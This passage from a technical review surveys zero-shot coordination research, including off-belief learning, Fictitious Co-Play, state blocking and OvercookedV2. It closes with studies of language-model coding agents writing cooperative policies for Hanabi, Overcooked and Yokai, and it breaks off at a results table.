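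The bots run on a server so developers cannot train against them. Entrants register their experiment in advance, may train on 3,079 published human games, and get 1,000 test games. Level-4 off-belief learning had the highest score among the initial two-player entries, 21.04, although it used no human data. An agent trained to play with a clone based on the published games scored 19.41, Other-Play scored 13.91, and ordinary independent PPO scored 10.16. An agent that Dizdarević and colleagues trained with a clone based on the full dataset scored 22.59, so the published games are too few for current methods to learn the conventions well.

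### What inter-seed cross-play misses

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods on both kinds of test, using four trained agents for each. They also included the Will-Hanabi bot, a program written by Hanabi players that follows the most basic H-group conventions and averages 21.05 points when playing with itself.

| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
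|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 (PPO version) | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High-entropy training has the best inter-seed cross-play score, almost 9 points above ordinary PPO's, but the worst score with the human-like AH2AC2 bots. Its score with the bots is 2 points below ordinary PPO's, which is within the uncertainty because ordinary PPO's results vary widely between runs. Level-4 off-belief learning scores slightly lower than high-entropy training in inter-seed cross-play but 8 points higher with the bots.

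Runs of one method can agree on conventions that nobody else uses. The high-entropy agents' scores with the AH2AC2 bots hardly differ across the four runs, which suggests that all four learned nearly the same conventions, which the bots do not share. The self-play bot in the Other-Play trial with people had shown the same mismatch.

Off-belief learning may do better because it builds its conventions on the literal meaning of hints, and people also use that meaning. More levels do not necessarily help. With the AH2AC2 bots, the level-6 agents scored almost 5 points less than the level-4 agents, but the two groups also used different learning algorithms, so the extra levels may not be the cause.

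Chirra and colleagues call high inter-seed cross-play necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination. It is a reasonable minimum requirement for agents that will play only with others trained by the same method. For play with people, even ranking methods by their cross-play scores can mislead, and testing with a single set of human-like bots is not enough to correct the ranking. For example, level-4 off-belief learning scores 19.70 with the AH2AC2 bots but only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both kinds of bot follow H-group conventions.

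## Overcooked: training with varied partners to work with strangers

Cooks in Overcooked can fail by misreading each other's moves, as Hanabi players do, but also by blocking each other's way or waiting at the wrong pot. Carroll and colleagues built their version of the game to measure how much worse self-play agents score when the other cook is a person. Later researchers have mostly argued about whether the agents score worse because they learned conventions that people don't share or because people lead them into situations that didn't come up in training.

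### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues first recorded people playing with each other, keeping 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. They split the games in half and trained a network on each half to predict a player's next move, a method called behaviour cloning. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a new human in tests. The networks sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

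A "human-aware" agent then used PPO to learn to cook with the first network. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with this partner from the start never learned to play well, because it let its competent partner do the work. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the cloned partner. They compared this agent with an ordinary self-play agent and with one from a population of three agents that trained together.

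With the stand-in human, the self-play and population agents scored far less than with their own training partners. They struggled even to match the cloned network, while the human-aware agent did much better. Sixty people recruited online then played the five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population). In some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people.

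The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits, which a cloned network cannot do. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games, including many in which people got in the agent's way, apparently to see whether it would break. With those games included, the difference from self-play falls just short of significance (p = 0.06).

Many of the failures seemed to occur because the agents and people followed different conventions. In Coordination Ring, a narrow loop, self-play agents expected everyone to move in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited there while the human filled the other. The human-aware agent used both pots and often adapted to the human's choice of route.

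Carroll and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation. A cloned network behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with it may help simply by exposing an agent to more situations, whether or not the network resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, because population training should also make agents more robust, but it had not helped.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether an agent needs human data at all. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), builds a varied pool of artificial partners:

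1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze all of them, so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent that plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the pool.

Partners trained from different seeds learn different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right, and their older versions add less skilled partners without extra training. Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent can adapt. Its network has a memory, so it can adjust to a partner during a game.

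The table gives the average number of soups per game with partners the agent had not met in training. In the last column, the researchers varied the partners' network designs to make up for the missing versions.

| Partner in the test | Full FCP | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
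| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the unfinished versions reduced the number of soups made with the cloned human by more than half. Reducing the number of seeds from 32 to 4 lowered the score only from 10.6 to 8.4, and increasing the number to 128 raised the score only to 10.8. The large effect of unfinished partners is surprising if conventions are the main difficulty, since the finished agents have the settled conventions. An untrained agent has none, but it leaves the kitchen in unusual states. The result therefore fits the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, although the unfinished partners also teach the agent to help less skilled cooks.

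In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. They earned 10 cents per soup, for an average bonus of $6.74, or about three soups per game. Teams with FCP agents delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play agents, agents from a jointly trained population, or agents trained with a clone of human play (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred FCP to each of the other agents, though the preference over the agent trained with a clone was only just significant (p = 0.047).

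In four of the five kitchens, FCP agents spent more of their time moving than the other agents did, which suggests they were blocked less often. Like people, they used both pots about equally. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" and that others got stuck.

The trial shows that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but it is a weaker test of whether such data is useful. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of them to train the cloned partner. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many.

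### Making partners differ

FCP relies on chance to make its partners different. If most seeds lead to the same way of cooking, adding more of them adds little. Several later methods therefore reward variety directly. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, summarise one of them, maximum-entropy population training (MEP), as maximising the entropy of the population's average policy. For N partners with policies π₁ to π_N, the average policy in situation s is

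π̄(a | s) = (1/N) · Σ πᵢ(a | s)

and the population learns to maximise

average return − α · E[ Σ π̄(a | s) log π̄(a | s) ]

where the sum in the second line runs over actions, the expectation E averages over situations, and α sets how much variety counts.

Suppose two partners reach a fork in Coordination Ring. If both always go clockwise, the entropy is zero. If one always goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if both toss a coin each time, so the entropy term cannot distinguish two firm conventions from two undecided cooks. The return does distinguish them, because undecided cooks block each other and deliver less soup.

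In 2021, Lupu and colleagues proposed trajectory diversity, which compares whole games instead of single moves. It rewards a population when its members' sequences of play are easy to tell apart.

GAMMA, a 2024 method, generates new partners instead of relying on a fixed list. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, explain how such generative methods work. The first step is to collect games from an existing population, such as one trained with MEP. One network compresses each game into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises how the partner played. A second network learns to predict the partner's next move from z and the game so far. A penalty keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve. Drawing a new z from that curve then produces a new partner, which may mix the habits of several old ones. The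 new partners derive from the recorded games, so they are unlikely to play in a style that never occurred in those games.

All these partners are trained to get as much reward as possible, but people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes in which a person prefers to make tomato soup. The FCP agent put onions in the same pot anyway, which made the soup worthless. To address this, Ni and colleagues' pool gives each partner its own random extra rewards during self-play, so that the partners have different preferences.

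### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar states?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the simpler explanation. They first illustrated it with a variant of the cat-and-dog guessing game. Alice presses one of several buttons, each with two light bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. Bob can always read the answer from the bulb's number, whichever button Alice presses, so they need no prior agreement. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random understood every partner.

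To see whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, they trained ten self-play agents in the usual way and ten more with added starting states:

1. Agents from different runs play together, and the program saves every tenth state of these games.
2. Each agent continues to train only with itself, but its games start from randomly chosen saved states instead of the normal opening.
3. The researchers repeat both steps ten times during training, without increasing the total amount of practice.

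The agents never learn from playing with each other, so they cannot develop a shared convention that way. They practise only in situations that unfamiliar partners create. Each soup is worth 20 points in the scores below.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, added states | Cross-play, added states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
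| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, ordinary agents already played as well with strangers as with themselves. In the other three, the added states raised cross-play scores by 55 to 102 points, and no pair still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, because agents can do well with strangers by learning to handle more states.

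The evidence for that conclusion is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring it shrank from 118 points to 71, which is still large. The saved states came from games between the same ten agents that later met in the test, so each agent had practised in the situations its test partners tend to create. The experiment is therefore useful for diagnosis, but a developer could not prepare an agent for real strangers this way.

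Conventions probably explain part of the remaining difficulty in the ring layout, where cooks can go round in either direction. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a trial in this layout with 25 people and CoMeDi, a method designed to discover different conventions. The CoMeDi agent was the only one of four to score higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). The participants followed several conventions, and the paper attributes CoMeDi's success to finding several human-like conventions and coping better when people departed from them.

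A small cross-play gap does not guarantee good play with people either. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, including the human-aware one. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could stop the agents from making progress by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents then stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

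### Hidden recipes

In the original game, both cooks see everything, so neither has any information to pass on. OvercookedV2, a revised version, gives them a reason to communicate. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The game picks a recipe at random and displays it on a sign that only one cook can see. Delivering the wrong soup can cost points.

Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen for it:

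- **Grounded coordination.** The informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, at a small cost. Agents that train together save the cost by inventing a signal, such as putting an ingredient on a counter, which strangers misread.
- **Test-time protocol formation.** There is no button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out what a signal means during the game.
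- **Demo cook.** There is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook has to show the recipe by handling the right ingredients, and the other has to understand.

In the second kind of kitchen, cooks can't rely on a fixed set of signals. If an onion on the counter means "onion soup" to one cook and "the other soup" to another, a newcomer can learn which meaning a partner uses only by acting on one and seeing whether the delivery succeeds.

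The table gives the average self-play score, then the cross-play score, in the simpler version of each kitchen, with ten runs per method. Other-Play hides arbitrary labels from the agents during training, here by swapping the names of the recipe ingredients.

| Training | Grounded coordination | Test-time protocol | Demo cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154, −55 | 145, −81 | 172, 36 |
| Self-play, added states | 156, −17 | 161, −55 | 170, 112 |
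| Other-Play | 122, 4 | 121, −3 | 149, 47 |
| FCP | 64, 46 | 35, 6 | 22, 1 |

No method comes close to solving the first two kitchens with strangers. A cook who does nothing scores zero, so cross-play scores of 4 or −3 may only mean that the agents deliver few wrong soups. FCP has the best cross-play score in both kitchens, but it cooks much less soup even with a copy of itself. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of partners and think a larger one might help.

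The demo cook kitchen is less clearly a test of communication, because added states alone raised the cross-play score there from 36 to 112. Added states had also helped in the original game.

### Many kitchens, one partner

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, in the hope that the variety would force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues took up this idea in 2025 and called it cross-environment cooperation (CEC). A program generates many different kitchens, and the agent practises in them with only itself as a partner. Because the pots' positions vary between kitchens, a habit such as "always use the top pot" is of little use.

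The method is an alternative to FCP that varies the task instead of the partner. If unfamiliar states are the main problem, either kind of variety should help. Kang, Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), running each method ten times. The last row of the table is their own method.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
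|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| FCP | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

In these cross-play scores, CEC beat self-play in every kitchen, which supports the idea that varied tasks alone make agents better partners. However, it beat FCP only in Coordination Ring, despite training for three billion steps, compared with FCP's 30 million. CEC also needs a program that generates new kitchens, and an equivalent program may be hard to write for other tasks.

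MEP and GAMMA, which make partners differ in more elaborate ways, scored lower than FCP in all four kitchens. But in Burrito, a similar cooking game, Yang and colleagues found that GAMMA did better than FCP in one kitchen and about the same in three.

Comparisons like these depend heavily on how researchers set up the older methods. Kang and colleagues' self-play agents scored 10 with strangers in Forced Coordination, while Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents scored 138 in the kitchen of the same name, almost as much as FCP does here. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method separately for each environment.

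### Four approaches from 2026

Recent methods differ in which part of the problem they change.

| Method | What it changes | Main result | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | what the training partners avoid | highest cross-play score in four Overcooked kitchens | yes, 40 people |
| Theory-of-mind selection | how the agent chooses its policy | matched or beat one general policy in six of seven kitchens | no |
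| Joint attention (MATE) | what the agent sees of its partner | highest cross-play score in one OvercookedV2 kitchen | no |
| Partner prediction (PIP) | what the agent infers about a partner out of view | highest average scores in three games | yes, 66 people, in Burrito |

**State blocking** creates variety by making some situations unattractive. During training, the partner's ordinary reward r in state s becomes

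r − α · Σ 1 / (distance from s to s̃ + ε)

where the sum runs over one or more blocked states s̃, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that has to keep away from one corner of the kitchen finds another route and still delivers soup. The final agent trains half the time with such partners and half the time with itself, and it isn't told what its partner is avoiding.

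Blocking the only place to pick up plates would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state would lower the return, and gradually blocks the more harmful ones less often. In Counter Circuit, blocking all the states equally often reduced the cross-play score from 168 to 119, and removing the partners with blocked states reduced it to 38.

State blocking may work well in Overcooked largely because partners that take unusual routes lead the agent into unusual states, which gives it wider experience of the kitchen. Kang and colleagues also tested the method in a game with a more obvious coordination problem. Four agents start in the centre of a grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners but 77 with strangers. With strangers, FCP agents scored 236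 and state-blocking agents scored 957.

In the human trial, people played one-minute games of ordinary Overcooked without knowing which method had produced their partner. Agents trained with state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens. They also collided with people least often per soup, and people rated teamwork with them as the smoothest.

In **theory-of-mind selection**, Ni and colleagues sort the training partners into groups and train one specialist for each group. A single agent that has to suit every partner, as in FCP-style training, may learn a compromise that suits none of them very well. They measure how similar two partner pairs are by dividing the sum of their cross-play scores by the sum of their self-play scores. If two pairs each score 200 in self-play and 50 in each cross-play pairing, their similarity is (50 + 50) / (200 + 200), or 0.25, so they probably belong in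 different groups.

The agent also has networks that predict what its partner intends to do next, such as fetching an onion or delivering a soup. Each group has a network trained only on that group, and a general network is trained on all the groups. During a game, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's. It picks its first specialist at random because it hasn't yet seen its partner play.

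With limited vision, the method matched or beat a single general agent in all seven kitchens. Its advantage in Counter Circuit grew as the pool increased from 5 to 75 partners, which suggests the general agent had trouble using so much variety. But the test partners had learned with the same kind of random extra rewards as the training partners, and people may not fit into any of the groups.

Benintendi and colleagues based their method, MATE, on joint attention, the sharing of attention they used in their five-card game. They also tested MATE in the simpler demo cook kitchen, with 12 runs per method. It scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 104 for ordinary training, 117 for Other-Play and 125 for high-entropy training. The lead over high-entropy training is well within the margin of error. The agents could see a common part of the kitchen for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited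 their opportunity to use joint attention.

Other-Play's score of 117 is 70 points higher than the 47 that Gessler and colleagues reported. Benintendi and colleagues attribute this gain to showing each agent a view centred on itself instead of its position on a map of the whole kitchen. With the map, agents formed conventions about particular places. Adding joint attention gained another 15 points.

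**Partner prediction** deals with a cook who has walked out of sight. PIP, Yang and colleagues' method, builds on GAMMA-style generative partners, which are harder to learn when vision is limited because two partners may behave very differently out of view yet look the same in the recorded games. PIP first trains a teacher network that receives both cooks' views. A second network, which receives only one cook's view, then learns to produce the same summary of the partner's behaviour as the teacher. The playing agent also continually estimates where its partner is and what the partner is likely to do next.

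In Counter Circuit with a view of 5 × 5 squares, PIP scored 402 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 350 for GAMMA. In Burrito's open kitchen, GAMMA scored 163. The better generative model alone raised this to 182, the running estimates alone to 183, and both together to 249. The estimates helped most with partners who spent the most time out of sight. But in a kitchen that forces the cooks to work together, all the methods scored between 18 and 25, and PIP's small lead could be due to chance.

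Each person in the human trial played Burrito with three unnamed agents, one trained by each of PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, another generative method. Scores were highest with the PIP agent, and people ranked it first most often. Neither this trial nor the state-blocking trial used OvercookedV2's hidden recipes, so neither tested whether an agent and a person can agree on what a signal means while they play.

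## Coding agents that write policies for unseen partners

Other-Play, off-belief learning and the Overcooked methods all train neural networks over millions or billions of steps of play. A language model can instead read the rules of a game and write a policy as an ordinary computer program. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported that such programs cooperate well with programs from other runs and from other companies' models, even though each model could test its program only with copies of that program. The best programs beat every earlier method in OvercookedV2 and Yokai, but not in Hanabi.

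### The small games that earlier models failed

The result was surprising because slightly older models had done badly. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on nine small games, each built around one coordination problem. They told the models to aim for a high score with independently developed partners.

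One was the cat-and-dog game used to illustrate off-belief learning, in which showing Bob the animal guarantees 5 points and signalling with the light is risky. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and chose "on" to mean cat, despite writing in its reasoning that neither meaning was better. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as a warning and guessed "dog". Pairs of different models averaged well below the guaranteed 5 points.

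When the researchers told the models that their partner was a copy of themselves, the results got worse. GPT-5.2 went from showing Bob the animal about 75% of the time to about 5% of the time. Otherwise, it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

The model chose every move itself in those tests, but models that wrote a whole program in one attempt had similar trouble. Many matched animals to signals by putting both in order, but they used different orders. Some put "on" first and used it for cats, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and used "off" for cats. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

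Names can also help agents coordinate. In a small card game with two equally good conventions, separately written programs all used the same alphabetical rule and nearly always succeeded, while methods that ignore names can only get a lower, safe payoff. But in a game where one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow, the models did not agree on which to pull. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one that paid more.

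Hayler and colleagues found that some of these failures became less common when all the agents shared a short written principle telling them to avoid any choice that relies on an arbitrary convention. With this principle, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast always showed Bob the animal. However, it hurt performance in a ten-round version, where players have time to learn what a signal means. Grok 4.1 Fast's average with a copy of itself fell from 96 points out of 100 to 50 because it took the safe option in every round.

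### Two hours to write a program

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models more time and better tools. Each run goes as follows:

1. The language model receives the rules, a description of what each player can see and do, and a program template. It has no access to the game's source code or the internet.
2. It writes a program for both players, runs it against itself, reads the scores and revises it. It has to log the reason for each change and the result.
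3. After at most two hours, it keeps the version that it expects to do best with independently written partners. The instructions describe the self-play score as a check on competence rather than the goal, and suggest no strategy.
4. The finished program plays alone, without any further calls to the language model.

Each model did this six times, starting each run in an empty workspace with differently worded instructions so that two programs could not match merely because of shared wording. Each pair of programs then played 1,024 games. The main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, each with its company's own coding tool.

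The coding agents had no access to unseen partners during these two hours, but Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote its own substitutes. In one kitchen, it wrote several alternative partners and found that some of them could not read its two-marker signal. It then changed its program to try a different signal if the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in. This resembles training with a varied population, except that one agent wrote all the partners. According to the log, one type of partner remained incompatible.

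### Kitchens with hidden recipes

OvercookedV2 hides the recipe from one of the cooks. The table gives average cross-play scores between runs of the same model. The first column of scores shows the highest score that any of six earlier methods reached in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
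| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

Most of the earlier scores come from Gessler and colleagues' 2025 experiments, and later work has improved on some of them. In the simple demo cook kitchen, Benintendi and colleagues reached 132, which is still well below the programs' 174 to 197.

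The improvement is largest in the test-time protocol kitchens, where cooks have to work out during the game what each other's signals mean. In the wide version, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 in self-play and 218 in cross-play, while Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play.

In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the cook who knows the recipe puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the other cook adds to the pot. It records the response and reuses signals that have worked. If nothing happens, it tries another signal. When it plays the other cook, the program treats a signal that changes while food is already in the pot as a correction and revises the meaning it assigns to the signal.

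A program by Claude Fable 5.1 plays the cook by starting with 17 hypotheses about how its partner might be signalling. One is that standing on the left means the first recipe, and another is that the partner gives no useful signal. After each delivery, the program raises the probability of the hypotheses that fit the result. The language model chose these hypotheses in advance, so the program could still misinterpret a partner whose signals fit none of them.

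### Yokai

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turned the cooperative card game Yokai into a benchmark because the best methods had nearly perfect cross-play scores in Hanabi. The players must group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, then either turns over a hint card or places one on a face-down card. A hint may show several colours and need not be true, and nobody can look at or move a card once it has a hint on it.

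Instead of taking a turn, a player may end the game. If every colour then forms one connected group, the players score

5 × (hints still face down) + 2 × (hints turned over but not placed) + (correct hints) − (wrong hints)

The two-player game with nine cards has four hints. Using all four correctly earns only 4 points. Stopping with one hint face down, one turned over and two correctly placed earns 9 points (5 + 2 + 2). Stopping before the colours are grouped earns no points and incurs a small penalty. Players must therefore judge when both of them have done enough to stop, often relying on cards that only their partner has seen.

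In the perfect-memory version, the game keeps showing players the colours they have already looked at. These are the cross-play scores:

| Version | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

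One of GPT-6 Astra's programs assumes that two cards probably have the same colour if its partner has looked at both and then places them side by side. It uses this guess to plan but ends the game only when firmer evidence confirms every colour.

In the imperfect-memory game, Claude Fable 5.1's score of 6.9 and GPT-6 Astra's 6.5 are both above the human reference score of 5.7. That reference comes from only 25 games by five people, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues offer it as a rough illustration. A program also has an advantage when memory matters, because it can store each colour in a table, while a person has to remember it and a network has to learn to. The 16-card game is more informative because the game itself supplies the memory, and ordinary networks still failed to learn it even in self-play.

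### Programs from different companies

Six runs of one model share the same weights, so they may write similar programs. Chirra and colleagues therefore also paired programs by different models. In every version of OvercookedV2 and Yokai tested, these pairs scored higher than separate runs of the best earlier method did with each other. The best pair overall combined programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from rival companies. Some other pairs scored noticeably lower than their programs did in self-play.

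Language models do not always coordinate so well with models from other families. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) uses a game in which one model instance writes text to steer another towards the right word. It reports that, across seven models, pairs of different models did consistently worse than two instances of the same model. The receiver in that game has to understand a single message, whereas a cook can watch what happens and try again.

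### Newer models or more revision?

The programs differ from those of Hayler and colleagues in that newer models wrote them and could revise them after testing. To separate the effects of these two differences, Chirra and colleagues also had three models write a program in a single attempt. They made the comparison in ten games: the six kitchens, Hanabi and the three versions of Yokai.

Revision raised the cross-play score above the single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the wide test-time kitchen rose from 101 to 202. The coding tools helped little without test results. Programs the models wrote with the tools before seeing any scores beat the single attempts in only eight of the 30 comparisons.

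GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, needed revision least. The programs it wrote in a single attempt already beat the best trained networks in nine of the ten games, all except Hanabi. Weaker models gained too little from revision to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored only 4 in the wide test-time kitchen after revising its programs.

Newer models are not better at every kind of coordination. In the cat-and-dog game, Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed Bob the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2 when choosing its own moves. Claude Opus 5 showed it more often when it reasoned for longer. The new programs played only larger games, so it is unclear whether the same models would now pass all the small ones.

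Writing a program may also be easier for a language model than choosing each action itself. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), models that chose each action earned about 6% of the possible reward at every level of difficulty. That benchmark used different models and much longer tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Hanabi with written conventions

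In Hanabi, programs score lower with each other than trained networks do. The best cross-play score between programs written from the rules alone was 19.50, compared with more than 24 for networks from high-entropy training. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for what a long series of hints and plays implies, while a network can learn this from billions of steps.

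Human players often agree on conventions before a game, and a language model can read them. In a second condition, the models therefore also received the most basic H-group conventions, with examples. Under these conventions, a hint means that the receiver should either play a card or save it. It can mean "save" only if it touches the receiver's oldest unhinted card, which the receiver would otherwise discard next.

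Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple has reached 2. A partner tells a player who has received no hints that their second-oldest card is a 4. The hint doesn't specify a colour, but the card is not next in line for discarding, so the hint must mean "play", and the card must be a red, green or blue 4.

The table includes level-4 off-belief learning for comparison. The last two columns are for games with the human-like AH2AC2 bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the same basic conventions.

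| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
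| Hybrid, guided by Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid, guided by Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

When Claude Fable 5.1 is given the conventions, its programs average 20.25 with the Will-Hanabi bot, close to the bot's 21.05 with itself. Off-belief learning agents average 5.19, but they were not told the conventions and have no way to read them. When Fable is given only the rules, its programs keep nearly two thirds of their lead over off-belief learning. Fable could recall most of the conventions when asked, so it may have used some of them without being told to.

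The conventions did not help Fable with the AH2AC2 bots. Its average score fell by about a point, which could be due to chance. The conventions also hurt weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna's cross-play score fell from 13.19 to 0.93, so to benefit, a model evidently has to code well enough to implement the written conventions correctly.

In three-player games, some programs used a move called the finesse. One player gives a colour hint about a card that is not yet playable. The next player infers that they hold the card that must be played first and plays it, despite having received no hint about it. The hinted player then plays theirs. GPT-6 Astra's programs completed this sequence in 32% of the rare situations that allowed it, compared with 48% for the Will-Hanabi bot and none for ordinary trained networks.

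### Guiding a network with a program

The hybrid method in the last two rows combines a program's conventions with a network's skill. It trains a network by self-play with high entropy, but adds a penalty for disagreeing with the program:

loss = self-play loss − λ · E[ log π(a* | h) ]

Here h is everything the player has seen, a* is the move the program would make in that situation, π is the network's policy, and λ is 0.2. If the network gives the program's move a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.105, or about 0.02. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 0.46. The network can still choose a different move if that move earns enough extra reward.

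The penalty mainly determines which conventions the network learns. The hybrids score about as well as the best trained networks in self-play and cross-play, and higher than any other method compared when paired with either kind of bot. They score higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than it does with itself, presumably because they play their own half of the game better.

This advantage does not extend to larger groups. With five players, the hybrid guided by GPT-6 Astra scored 20.03 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while Astra's programs alone scored 20.91.

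### Do the models already know the answers?

The OvercookedV2 kitchens have been public since 2025, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of them and their solutions. Chirra and colleagues tested for this by asking models to name the six kitchens, draw them and explain their coordination problems. Another language model graded the answers.

On the recall test, Claude Fable 5.1 named all six kitchens and earned 66% of the available points, while GPT-6 Astra named none and earned 10%. No model drew any layout exactly. But Astra had the highest cross-play score of the four models in three of the six kitchens, and Fable should have done clearly better if knowledge of the benchmark explained the results. A model can still use training material that it fails to recall when asked, so this test can't rule out every influence of that material.

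For a stronger test, the researchers designed two new, larger kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, that require several kinds of coordination at once.

| Policy | Block Grid, self-play | Block Grid, cross-play | Pipeline Cook, self-play | Pipeline Cook, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
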